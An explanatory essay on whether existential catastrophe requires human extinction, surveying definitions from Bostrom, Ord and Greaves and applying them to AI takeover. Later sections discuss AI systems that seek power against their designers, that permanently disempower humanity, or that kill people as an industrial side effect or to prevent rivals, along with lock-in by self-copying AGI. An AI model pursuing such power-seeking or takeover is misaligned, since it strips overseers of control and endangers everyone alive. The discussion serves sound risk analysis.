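# Does an existential catastrophe require human extinction? The dispute over outcomes that leave people alive

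## What the term means and which outcomes are in dispute

Most philosophers who study the subject define an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. An existential risk is the possibility of such an event. Human extinction is the clearest example, but the usual definitions also cover some outcomes that people would survive, and writers disagree about whether those outcomes should count. This disagreement affects how to interpret a forecast of "existential risk from AI", which could cover only extinction or also include a permanent loss of control.

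Suppose an AI takes permanent control of the world and leaves a few million people alive. They have good food, medicine and plenty of leisure. The AI keeps the rest of the planet, and whatever it can reach beyond it, for its own purposes. Is this an existential catastrophe, even though humanity is not extinct?

In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guy Assadi describe almost the same case and count it as an existential catastrophe. In their version, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) with the wrong goals disempowers humanity but conserves *Homo sapiens*, much as people conserve giant pandas. Their answer depends on the further stipulation that the future this AI creates has close to zero value, and hardly at all on how comfortable the survivors are. Someone who reserves the term for human extinction would have to disagree, however bad they thought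 the outcome.

### The definitions from 2002 to 2020

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gave the term its present use. Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect, from one person to all of humankind, and by how badly. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it, while a terminal harm annihilates them or cripples them irreversibly. His examples of terminal harm to a single person were death, severe permanent brain damage and a lifetime in prison, so even this early definition included harms that leave their victims alive. An existential risk is both global and terminal, and its bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible but endurable on this scheme, because humanity could eventually recover.

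Bostrom divided existential risks into four kinds. Bangs are sudden extinctions. In crunches, human life continues but never develops into a more advanced, "posthuman" form. In shrieks, a posthuman civilization arises but achieves only a small part of what would have been desirable. In whimpers, such a civilization arises but gradually loses what was valuable in it. He lists a badly programmed superintelligence both as a bang, in which its goals lead it to annihilate humankind, and as a shriek, in which it takes over and carries out its faulty goals.

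Bostrom (2013) reworded the definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, so that an existential risk threatens either the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or the "permanent and drastic destruction of ...". The word "premature" allows that intelligent life might eventually end without anything having gone wrong. The word "desirable" makes explicit what the shrieks had already implied, that a civilization can grow in power and still lose the potential that matters.

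He also replaced the four classes with new ones based on technological maturity, a state in which civilization has come close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature.

| Class in Bostrom's 2013 scheme | What happens | Are people left? |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity ends before it reaches technological maturity | No |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity lives on but never reaches maturity, for instance after a collapse or on a lasting plateau | Yes |
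| Flawed realization | Civilization reaches maturity in a form that is dismal and beyond repair | Possibly |
| Subsequent ruination | Civilization reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good | Possibly |

The scenario in which an AI keeps a few million people alive probably counts as flawed realization, because the AI's technology may well become as advanced as possible while almost nothing good comes of it.

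Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, shortens the definition to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers this essentially equivalent to Bostrom's version. Ord drops the separate mention of extinction because an extinct humanity has no potential left, and he uses "humanity" as shorthand for something like Earth-originating intelligent life. His definition shifts the emphasis by treating extinction, which Bostrom put first, as one of several ways to lose that potential.

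Ord deliberately leaves vague how much of humanity's potential must be lost. In a passage that Michael Aird quotes in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, Ord requires only that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". A permanent collapse would qualify even if it left room for some minor kinds of flourishing, and the AI's takeover presumably would too. So would some outcomes that look nothing like disasters. Ord reasons that if humanity could one day do far better than it does now, then merely locking in the present state of the world would be an existential catastrophe. He compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child, which causes no suffering at the time but may do lasting damage to the child's life.

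### Risks, events and global catastrophes

Bostrom defines a risk and Ord defines an event, and confusing the two can make a claim hard to interpret. Aird's example is a biosecurity paper by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who assumed that each pandemic from a certain kind of research had a one in ten thousand chance of causing "an existential risk". Beard and colleagues pointed out that this is implausible when read literally, since any global pandemic carries at least a small risk of extinction. The figure makes sense only as the chance of extinction itself.

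A risk can also exist where the event is impossible. Some of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb worried that it would ignite the atmosphere. This was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the first test as an existential risk because people had to act on what they knew at the time.

Writing about climate change, Ord dates the catastrophe to the point of no return, which may come long before the worst of the harm. By the same reasoning, an AI catastrophe would occur at the takeover, or when the takeover became irreversible. A forecast for "this century" would then be about whether that moment comes this century, even if the last human died ten thousand years later.

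Global catastrophes are a different category. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković used the term loosely for serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. Aird's *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* quotes their rough limits: ten thousand deaths or ten billion dollars of damage would not qualify, but ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars would. Most global catastrophes would not be existential, because humanity could recover from them. An existential catastrophe might also involve no spike in deaths. Aird mentions societies that slide into a permanent dystopia which most of their members favour, so that nobody living there recognizes it as a catastrophe. If the AI killed billions of people on its way to power, that would be a global catastrophe by any definition, but whether it was also existential would depend on what happened afterwards.

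Even specialists do not always distinguish "existential" from "extinction". The review *Extinction of the human species* gives Bostrom's broad definition but treats the two terms as interchangeable because it covers only scenarios that bear on extinction. Aird advises writing "extinction" whenever one means extinction.

### Three outcomes that people could survive

Ord sorts existential catastrophes by whether they permanently leave the world without humans, without civilization, or with a civilization "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". The dispute is about the last two, in which people survive. Writers on AI usually discuss rule by machines separately from other dystopias, so there are three outcomes to consider: the permanent collapse of civilization, rule by machines, and other permanent dystopias.

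In an unrecoverable collapse, a nuclear war or a pandemic destroys civilization and advanced society never returns. Ord told Andy Fitch that this would mean humanity reduced forever to foraging. Much of the doubt about this outcome is over whether the collapse would be permanent. It would be if the survivors lacked what their ancestors had, such as a hospitable environment and, as Bostrom suggests, coal, oil and ores that a primitive society could easily reach. Bostrom was not certain of this, because surviving records of modern technology could make a second rise easier. He also thought crunches in general much less probable than bangs.

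Lock-in means that certain values, institutions or a distribution of power become effectively permanent. The standard example is a totalitarian world government under which most future people live badly. Ord also includes worlds that permanently adopt a single fundamentalist religion or never recognize some serious injustice. Earlier tyrannies could end through succession, revolt or changes of belief, but MacAskill and Assadi argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because it could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and check its goals against the original version. They think some kind of lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Their estimate covers lock-in of any kind, but on a broad definition a lock-in is an existential catastrophe only if it shuts out most of the good that the future could have held.

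The opening case involves permanent disempowerment by AI, in which humans lose control over their collective future, whether or not they survive. Ord compares this to the situation of chimpanzees, an intelligent species whose fate depends almost entirely on humans. Disempowerment could happen without a sudden seizure of power. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects people to voluntarily hand over more and more power until AIs control the future, and he doubts that humans would survive long under those conditions.

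Vladimir Nesov is less pessimistic about survival. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he argues that AIs trained on human writing may end up caring about people a little, which could be enough because a mature superintelligence could support humanity with a trivial share of its resources. People might then live very well, but they would be permanently disempowered because the AIs would already hold nearly all the matter and energy that humans would need to become their equals. A commenter called this balance fragile because AIs that valued people slightly less would let them die out, and AIs that valued them slightly more would share power. Nesov grants that the outcome depends entirely on this minimal goodwill.

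Leonard Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, gives human extinction as an example of permanent disempowerment. A reader could therefore accept his conclusion, that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, without knowing whether anyone would be left alive. Disempowerment is the hardest of the three outcomes to classify, because disempowered people might still be perfectly well off. It is also central to Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI.

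### Why extinction may not be enough

MacAskill and Assadi write that human extinction is "neither necessary nor sufficient for existential catastrophe". The three outcomes above illustrate why it isn't necessary. Greaves tries to define existential catastrophe using extinction alone and has to revise the definition several times, which is the clearest illustration of why extinction isn't sufficient.

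She begins with the simplest definition, that an event is an existential catastrophe if and only if it is the extinction of the human species. But every species eventually goes extinct, if only because the universe will one day run out of usable energy. If humanity lasted as long as physics permits, its end would not be a catastrophe in any sense relevant to a decision. The definition therefore has to specify *premature* extinction.

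Defining extinction as the end of *Homo sapiens* also raises a difficulty, because the species might evolve until biologists would class its descendants as something else, and that would not be alarming in itself. Genetically enhanced people or AI might also replace humans altogether. Greaves argues that, from an impartial point of view, this need not be a catastrophe either, so long as the successors have the properties that make humans special, which she takes to be intelligence and a high degree of sentience, meaning the capacity for well-being. The definition also cannot simply refer to such life "on Earth", because nothing essential would be lost if Earth became uninhabitable while humanity's descendants flourished on other planets. But if life from Earth died out everywhere, an unrelated alien civilization would be no consolation. She therefore arrives at the "premature extinction of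 Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

The word "sentient" in Greaves's definition matters if an AI kills every human. Bostrom's extinction clause mentions only intelligent life, and such an AI would itself be intelligent and would have originated on Earth. Read literally, that clause would not apply, and the killing would have to qualify under the other half of his definition, as a destruction of potential. Greaves's definition covers the case if the AI feels nothing, but might not if the AI is sentient and life goes well for it. She adds in a note that even an unfeeling AI could go on to create large numbers of beings with good lives, in which case its takeover need not be an existential catastrophe, even if it caused human extinction.

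Many people will find that hard to accept. Greaves makes the claim only from an impartial standpoint. Someone with a special concern for human beings, or for those now alive, can consistently regard replacement by happy machines as a disaster. Whether the opening case is an existential catastrophe may likewise depend less on the few million survivors than on what the AI does with everything else.

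Greaves considers her extinction-based definition useful but too narrow, and then defines existential catastrophe by the expected value it destroys. She, Bostrom and Ord all hold that outcomes short of extinction should count if they are permanent and bad enough. Others would mention only extinction, at least in public. A one-sentence warning about AI did this in 2023, and the LessWrong post *Levels of Doom* defends the restriction as "a good fence to maintain". MacAskill and Assadi would stop relying on a threshold. They think people who care about the long term should work to avoid bad lock-ins and improve the rest, whether or not the difference is large enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

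## The case for counting outcomes short of extinction

The main argument for a broad definition starts from why extinction would be so bad. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that human extinction would be far worse than the deaths of 99% of the people alive, because it would also prevent every later generation from existing. His comparison assumes that the surviving 1% would rebuild. If their descendants instead foraged in small bands until an asteroid or a volcano killed them, most of the loss that makes extinction worse would still occur. A permanent world tyranny could waste about as much of the future without killing anybody. So if extinction matters because of the future it destroys, any outcome that destroys nearly as much should also count as an existential catastrophe.

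The argument works only for people who accept that premise. Someone who dreads extinction mainly because eight billion people would die, or because they are attached to the human species, has no reason to put a bloodless tyranny in the same category.

### Measuring the loss

Greaves gives the argument an exact form. She starts with the expected value of humanity's future, which is the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. The cost of an event C is the amount by which it lowers this average. She compares that with the cost of X, the immediate but painless extinction of humanity. C is an existential catastrophe if its cost exceeds a large fraction, α, of the cost of X:

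E[V] − E[V if C] > α × (E[V] − E[V if X])

She suggests 90% for α but says 50% would also be reasonable, since "a large fraction" is vague. The formula uses only differences in value, so nobody has to decide what a future is worth in absolute terms.

Suppose the expected value of the future is 100 today and 0 after extinction. An event counts as an existential catastrophe at α = 50% if it lowers the expected value below 50, and at α = 90% if it lowers it below 10. Now suppose a dictatorship takes over the world. The future is worth 2 if the dictatorship lasts, but there is a 1% chance that people overthrow it and regain the full 100. The expected value is then 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100, or about 3. Suppose instead that a war destroys civilization. The future is then worth 5 if the survivors never rebuild and 100 if they do.

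| Invented event | Chance of full recovery | Expected value left | Counts at α = 50%? | Counts at α = 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship | 1% | About 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Collapse, recovery likely | 80% | 81 | No | No |
| Collapse, recovery doubtful | 30% | 33.5 | Yes | No |

The two collapses could have the same death toll and differ only in the odds of recovery. A collapse of this kind counts as an existential catastrophe at α = 50% if the chance of recovery is below about 47%, and at α = 90% only if it is below about 5%. Two people who agreed on everything that would follow a nuclear war could therefore disagree about whether it was one, because they had chosen different values of α.

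Outcomes worse than extinction count as well. If the dictator filled the world with suffering and made the future worth −20, the loss would be 120.

The formula assumes that extinction would be enormously bad. Some people deny this, for instance because they care much more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness. If they thought the future was worth less than extinction, the right-hand side would be negative, and even an event that changed nothing would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves accepts that they would need a different benchmark, but she expects that many of them would still want a term that covers a permanent global tyranny.

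### Why probabilities matter

Bostrom and Ord speak of destroying humanity's potential, and "potential" could mean the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves rejects this reading with a case much like the dictatorship above, in which a totalitarian regime has about a 1% chance of being overthrown and otherwise lasts until humanity dies out. The best possible future is as good as it was before the takeover, so on this reading humanity has lost no potential. Even extinction may not make the best future impossible, because a freak quantum fluctuation could restore humanity atom by atom. The takeover makes good futures less likely, and expected value takes that into account.

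Potential could also mean the value humanity could expect if it acted as well as possible from now on. Greaves thinks this reading would exclude many of the cases people worry about, such as a lasting tyranny, which they fear because they do not expect humanity to act well. She concludes that the best reading of "potential" is expected value. If people overthrew the regime against the odds, its takeover would still have been a catastrophe. She would call their escape an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that raises expected value about as much as an existential catastrophe lowers it.

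A simpler definition would classify an event by how much value it actually destroyed. But helping a stranger across the road could then be an existential catastrophe if it led, through an untraceable chain of effects, to a world tyranny a century later. And after a takeover, nobody could be sure that a catastrophe had occurred as long as the regime might still fall. Greaves finds this definition defensible but prefers to judge events by the probabilities that the available evidence supports.

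A careless use of the formula can count a discovery as an existential catastrophe even though the discovery does no damage. In a case she calls Secret lock-in, a dictatorship uses AI to make itself permanent, and only its inner circle knows. Everyone else reasonably hopes to overthrow it until they learn the truth. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they had given a 10% chance to a permanent regime, with a future worth 2, and a 90% chance to regaining the full 100. The expected value was 90.2, and the discovery cuts it to 2.

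Greaves proposes asking what an event would cause instead of what it would reveal. Finding out about a lock-in does not make one more likely, so the 10% and the expected value of 90.2 stay the same. This method is called counterfactual imaging, as opposed to conditioning, the ordinary way of updating on news. She concedes that the choice between them may not affect how anyone should spend resources, because people cannot avoid bad news about the regime without also giving up the chance of good news. But it does affect when the catastrophe counts as having happened, which matters for any forecast with a deadline.

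Her preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent. Otherwise, it could include a case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people this century and life then returns to normal, since the loss could be as great as that from extinction. That would be appalling, but in the cases people worry about, the future stays bad.

### Would survivors rebuild?

Whether a collapse of civilization would count as an existential catastrophe depends largely on the chance of recovery, which few researchers have tried to estimate. Luisa Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, studied whether a collapse would kill everyone within about a generation. She judged this fairly unlikely even if a catastrophe killed 99.99% of people (leaving 800,000 survivors), wrecked infrastructure and temporarily changed the climate.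 Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

Much of her argument is that scattered groups would not all die out together. If 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. This calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent, so a threat that reached all of them, such as severe global cooling, would make extinction more likely.

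Rodriguez's study does not assess whether the survivors would stagnate forever. In an interview, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris 2021), she guessed that recovery would take a couple of thousand years at the longest. Humanity took far longer to industrialize the first time, but survivors would know that farming and machines were possible and would have tools to copy. She thought that at least dozens of libraries would survive in places where the climate preserves books. At the growth rate of the 1960s, a world that had lost 90% of its people would replace them in about a century.

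Recovery could still be slow or fail. The growth rate of the 1960s was the fastest in history, and a society without modern medicine might grow much more slowly. Rodriguez herself mentioned that people went centuries without knowing how to make Roman concrete, although examples were still standing, and that one group of Tasmanians apparently lost the ability to make fire. She also worried that civilization might keep recovering and collapsing until a natural disaster destroyed it. A Happier World, a video channel, expects humanity to recover even if 99% of people die, but warns, as Bostrom did, that survivors might lack easily accessible coal. No known collapse has killed more than a fifth of the world's population, so all of these estimates go well beyond the historical record.

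Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, also considers an unrecoverable collapse unlikely but does not rule it out. In a comment on the video from A Happier World, he said it was more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world. The invented example assumed that a rebuilt civilization would be worth the full 100. If it were permanently harsher and worth only 40, an 80% chance of rebuilding would give an expected value of 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 5, or 33. The collapse would then count as an existential catastrophe at α = 50%, even though people would probably regain all their technology.

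Even human extinction might not count as an existential catastrophe if another intelligent species later evolved. In a commentary on Greaves's paper, Vasco Grilo argues that one almost certainly would, and that it would be sentient, if an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs wiped out humanity. He puts the chance that no such species would evolve at about 0.05%, assuming that this would take 132 million years on average and that Earth will remain habitable for a billion years. The 132 million years is double the time since that asteroid struck. It is based on a single case, which people could observe only because intelligence did evolve, so the estimate deserves little weight. Grilo makes an exception for extinction caused by a malevolent AI, which would remain and prevent any new species from controlling the future.

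### Could a bad regime last?

Tyrannies have usually fallen; Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted twelve years. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that AGI could remove the usual causes of their collapse. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and one that relied on loyal AIs would not depend on ageing leaders or troops who might turn disloyal. If it already dominated the world, a rival would be unlikely to overtake it through new technology.

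The argument has to show that an institution could preserve its values, keep acting on them and defend itself. Preserving the values is the easiest part. If copies are stored in many places, the chance that random damage corrupts most of them falls exponentially with the number of copies, and only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

It is harder to make sure that the AIs keep acting on the original values. They would have to learn about new situations, which might change what they valued, as it does in people. The institution could consult a fresh copy of the original AI before important decisions, or take a majority vote among AIs with different experiences. At the extreme, it could forbid any line of thought that might change its values. *AGI and Lock-in* considers it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate this kind of drift.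 But this requires AIs that reliably pursue the goals people give them, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. If the problem remains unsolved, the paper expects misaligned AIs to end up ruling the world, so politics would not return to normal.

An institution that already dominated the world could defend itself by watching everyone closely enough to stop them from building rival armies or leaving for other planets. The report expresses especially high confidence that a civilization on Earth could remain stable for millions of years, but less confidence about trillions, partly because aliens might intervene.

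These conclusions concern what would be feasible, and the report says much less about whether anyone would do it. A durable institution also wouldn't have to be a bad one, since people might use the same methods to protect democracy or basic rights. Still, the argument matters for the invented dictatorship, which at α = 90% would stop counting as an existential catastrophe if its chance of being overthrown rose above about 8%. An 8% chance of ever falling looks far too low for a regime run by mortal people with rivals abroad, but it is at least plausible for a regime with AGI.

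### The objection to any threshold

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi accept a broad definition but ask why anyone should focus only on drastic losses. If the threshold α is 90%, a lock-in that destroyed 91% of the future's expected value would count as an existential catastrophe and one that destroyed 89% would not. This distinction affects more than terminology because Bostrom based a rule of action on it. Under his rule, Maxipok, people who want to do good impartially should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

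MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of an action into two parts to show what the rule leaves out. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript x refers to the action, and b refers to a baseline in which one wastes the time or money instead.

Change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making a future without catastrophe better or worse.

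In one example, small terrorist groups can build bioweapons that would kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce this century's risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian rule and less cultural and moral diversity, making civilization 5% less valuable at all future times. If K_b is 1, the existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1, or +0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1), or −0.05. The total is −0.04, so the world government does more harm than good. Under Maxipok it should be created anyway, because a 5% loss is much too small to be an existential catastrophe. With a 5% loss, the government would be worth having only if it removed a risk greater than 5%. A rule that considered extinction alone would lead to the same mistake, so the example does not favour the extinction-only definition.

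Maxipok would be safe to follow if nearly every likely future were either close to the best possible or close to worthless, whatever anyone did. MacAskill and Assadi call this claim Dichotomy. Bostrom recognized that the usefulness of existential risk as a concept depended on something like it, writing that it would be "a less useful tool" if the plausible futures varied continuously from good to bad. He also suggested that we might expect a sharp division because many sufficiently good civilizations might gradually approach the best course.

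MacAskill and Assadi doubt this, because an immortal dictator might learn what was good and not care, or might avoid any argument that could change his mind. They also consider the view that value has an upper limit that any flourishing civilization would nearly reach. But suffering seems to have no such limit, since a hell ten times larger is plausibly ten times worse, so bad futures could still differ enormously. They are undecided about whether the best use of resources is a thousand times better than almost any other. Even if it is, different groups might divide space among themselves. If those who wanted the best use controlled 30% of the resources, the future would have roughly 30% of its possible value.

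Some readers objected that one bad recommendation does not refute Maxipok, which Bostrom offered only as a rule of thumb, and that critics need to show that another rule would work better in practice. One of them defended a weaker form of Dichotomy, on which most lock-ins that predictably lead away from the best futures leave civilization with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had. Those lock-ins would be existential catastrophes even at α = 90%, so people following Maxipok would already try to prevent them. If this weaker form is true, Maxipok would still work in most cases, but it is as speculative as the stronger form. Another reader pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in.

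A defender of maxipok could also argue that nothing short of an existential catastrophe has lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi reply that someone who thinks the effects of even a global dictatorship eventually fade should go further and aim only at the survival of a civilization that originated with humans. That aim would be met even if an AI killed everyone and built its own civilization.

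## Whether permanent disempowerment by AI counts

An argument that AI will take control of the world does not by itself show that the result would be an existential catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2022) treats the step from takeover to catastrophe as a separate, final premise and gives it a probability, so readers can see how much his conclusion depends on it.

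Carlsmith loosely follows Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures that civilization could realistically reach. The word "realistically" excludes wonderful futures that AI rulers could choose but almost certainly wouldn't, just as Carlsmith could jump out of a window but won't.

In a footnote, Carlsmith admits his definition is hard to make precise. Using expected value instead would require a view on how much the future is worth now. Mere bad news could also count as an existential catastrophe, such as the discovery that the universe is much smaller than people thought. And it would be unclear whose probabilities to use, since a person's present guess may differ from what they would believe after six months of thought. Carlsmith leaves these problems open and invites readers to substitute their own definition. Greaves later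 proposed answers to much the same problems.

### Six premises and their probabilities

The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. The danger is that some will seek such power against their designers' intentions because their objectives are flawed.

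Carlsmith published his probabilities in April 2021. Each is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all the premises are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability of the chain so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
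| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause great damage (say, over a trillion dollars) | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

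The last two results are close only because Carlsmith is almost certain of the sixth premise. A reader who agreed with him about what the AIs would do, but gave that premise 50%, would get 2.7%. Carlsmith spends little time on it and remarks, "I haven't thought about this one very much". He is much less sure about the other premises. His total ranged from about 1% with optimistic inputs to about 40% with pessimistic ones, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

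In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. Complete certainty about the sixth premise would have raised it only to 5.4%, so he must have come to think that disempowerment itself was more likely. He restated the argument in 2025, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) reproduces that version. It has the same six premises, and the last is still that the disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

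### Would the AIs' future be worth anything?

MacAskill and Assadi assume in their panda case that the AI's future has almost no value, which makes the sixth premise true by stipulation. Without that assumption, a defender of the premise needs a reason to expect the AIs' purposes to be worthless, or at least much worse than humanity's.

One reason to doubt this is that highly intelligent minds might all arrive at the same goals because those goals are objectively right. Carlsmith finds this argument unconvincing. If someone programmed an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent would not lead it to see that it ought to win, or to reduce poverty instead. But he concedes that intelligence and good aims might go together in practice, even if any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with any goal.

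Intelligent agents might also converge on cooperation because it benefits them. Carlsmith considers this harder to assess. He points out that intelligent, strategic people have committed many atrocities, and that an agent's incentive to cooperate depends on how much power the others have. AIs far more powerful than humans might gain little from treating people well.

He mentions several other grounds for optimism without pursuing them. The AIs might be conscious and enjoy their lives, or get much of what they want, or share some human values because their training partly worked. These possibilities are harder to dismiss than convergence because they don't require the AIs to discover any moral truth, and even AIs with strange goals might have good lives.

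Even someone quite pessimistic about AI successors could reject the sixth premise on a strict reading. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AIs would create a future as good as the one humanity could otherwise expect, and an 80% chance that they would create nothing of value. Disempowerment would then destroy 80% of the future's expected value. Most people would call that a drastic loss, but it is below the 90% threshold that Greaves suggests.

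Thorstad lists further ways to reject the sixth premise, although his own objections concern whether AIs would seek power on that scale. Some philosophers hold that creating happy people who would not otherwise exist does not make the world better, so a lost future is not a loss in the way Carlsmith assumes. Others expect humanity's descendants to suffer, or think that wiser and more numerous successors might replace us. Thorstad offers these as reasons why "a future without humanity" might not be catastrophic, but the sixth premise is about a future without human *control*, in which people might still be alive. His first reason applies to both cases because it concerns everyone who might live later. It does not address harm to the people alive at the time, whom a takeover could kill or oppress.

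### Losing power and giving it up

Carlsmith limits the sixth premise to unintentional disempowerment. He thinks that sharing power with AIs, especially conscious and cooperative ones, may eventually be right, and that some AIs may have a just claim to political rights. He does not argue that humans have a deep right to rule the systems they build. He worries that people will lose control before they understand what is at stake and can choose among the alternatives.

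This restriction fits poorly with his definition, which concerns only how good the remaining futures are. If people knowingly handed the world to AIs that then wasted it, the loss would be just as great as if the AIs had seized it. The restriction makes more sense as a point about probabilities. People who took their time and understood the AIs would be less likely to hand power to bad ones, while a takeover involves no such selection. One could also think that it matters in itself for humanity to choose its own future, but then losing control would be bad even if the AIs governed well.

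The word "disempowerment" is itself ambiguous. Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three meanings:

- *Domination*: AIs have illegitimate power over what people do.
- *Incapacitation*: people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for instance because they cannot get food or form relationships.
- *Disenfranchisement*: humanity has no influence over the decisions that shape civilization.

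The few million comfortable survivors in the opening case are disenfranchised, and perhaps dominated, but not incapacitated. The sixth premise seems obvious if one pictures incapacitation, since a permanent inability to live well is plainly terrible. Disenfranchisement is the harder case, and Bales notes that much of the discussion of AI takeover centres on it. He mostly sets aside how bad each kind would be, but he observes that a cruel dictator losing control to AIs would differ from a democracy losing it. How bad disenfranchisement is depends partly on what humans would have done with their influence.

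Bales also describes how disenfranchisement could lead to extinction. At present, people who care whether humanity continues make many of the important decisions. Replacing them with AIs that did not care would remove that safeguard, even if the AIs had no wish to harm anyone.

### How many people would die in a takeover?

Under an extinction-only definition, the sixth premise would become a prediction that everyone dies. Several researchers have estimated how likely this is, and most consider a takeover much more likely than extinction.

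*Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* breaks down the separate guesses that Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published in 2023 for outcomes people often combine as p(doom). He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounts for 11 points of that 20%, and other causes, such as more destructive wars, account for the other 9. He gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within the same ten years.

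At least 26 of those 46 percentage points must therefore come from futures in which most people are still alive after ten years. Takeover accounts for 22 points and additional extinction risk for 9, so the other 15 must come from futures ruined in some other way. Christiano could reasonably have given 20%, 22% or 46% as his probability of "doom".

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research guesses that if AI took over, about half of the people alive would die on average, and there would be about a 25% chance of literal extinction. Multiplying that 25% by the 5.4% probability of disempowerment from Carlsmith's original chain gives about a 1.4% probability of extinction by this route. This is a rough comparison, because the two writers do not define a takeover in exactly the same way.

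Greenblatt assumes that AIs with all the power and no reason to keep humans alive would kill them, most likely as a side effect of industry, for example by boiling the oceans or taking the Earth apart for materials. But keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so even a very slight concern for humans might be enough to save them. He puts the chance that the AIs have some such motive at about 85%, either because they care a little themselves or because others who care, such as aliens, offer them something in return for sparing humans. He also gives a 20% chance that such a small motive would fail to keep people alive, for example because rival AIs were racing to expand their industry.

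He puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%, after adjusting for AIs that care more than slightly. He adds about 4 points for AIs that actively want to kill people and about 5 for deaths in the takeover itself, since a pandemic or a war might help the AIs win. The total is roughly 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the average share of people killed across all cases is around half.

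Whether an AI that cares slightly about humans would spare them depends largely on what "slightly" means. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* compared the AI to a shopper who values peaches at five dollars and apples at five cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of his budget on apples. Even a billionth of the reachable universe might be a whole galaxy, and an AI could prefer to use that galaxy for something else. Greenblatt replied that he meant a willingness to give up about a billionth of one's resources, and that people have such motives, since few would kill an alien species to gain one more galaxy. His reply clarifies the assumption but does not show that AIs would have these motives, and the commenter thought it a poor description of agents trained to maximize rewards.

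There is also a strategic reason for an AI to kill people. According to *But why would the AI kill us?*, killing humans would be easier than watching them closely enough to stop them from building a rival. This reason applies even if feeding people takes almost none of the AI's resources, but it weakens as the AI's power becomes more secure.

John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt in a LessWrong post, expects an AI takeover to kill either few people or nearly everyone. He argues that people facing boiling oceans would fight back, and that an AI that had to defeat them would have little reason to stop halfway. He compares this to fatal airliner crashes, of which about half kill everyone aboard and only a small minority kill an intermediate share. If a takeover happens, he expects about 89% of people to die. His worst category includes both extinction and the survival of a tiny remnant of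 humanity in zoo-like conditions. The two outcomes have nearly the same death toll, but under a definition that requires extinction, only the first would be an existential catastrophe.

All of these numbers are guesses, and Christiano and Greenblatt warn against putting much weight on theirs. Zachary Freitas Groff (2023) also found a gap between control and extinction, using a different method. In *AI Reference Classes*, he looked at events that advanced AI might resemble, such as the rise of human intelligence or of corporations. Depending on how he combined them, the average probability of extinction from AI by 2070 was between 0.03% and 4%. The average for AI control over the resources that humans now hold was about 16% to 26%. But the second figure measures an expected degree of control, which could be partial or temporary, so it is not the probability of permanent disempowerment.

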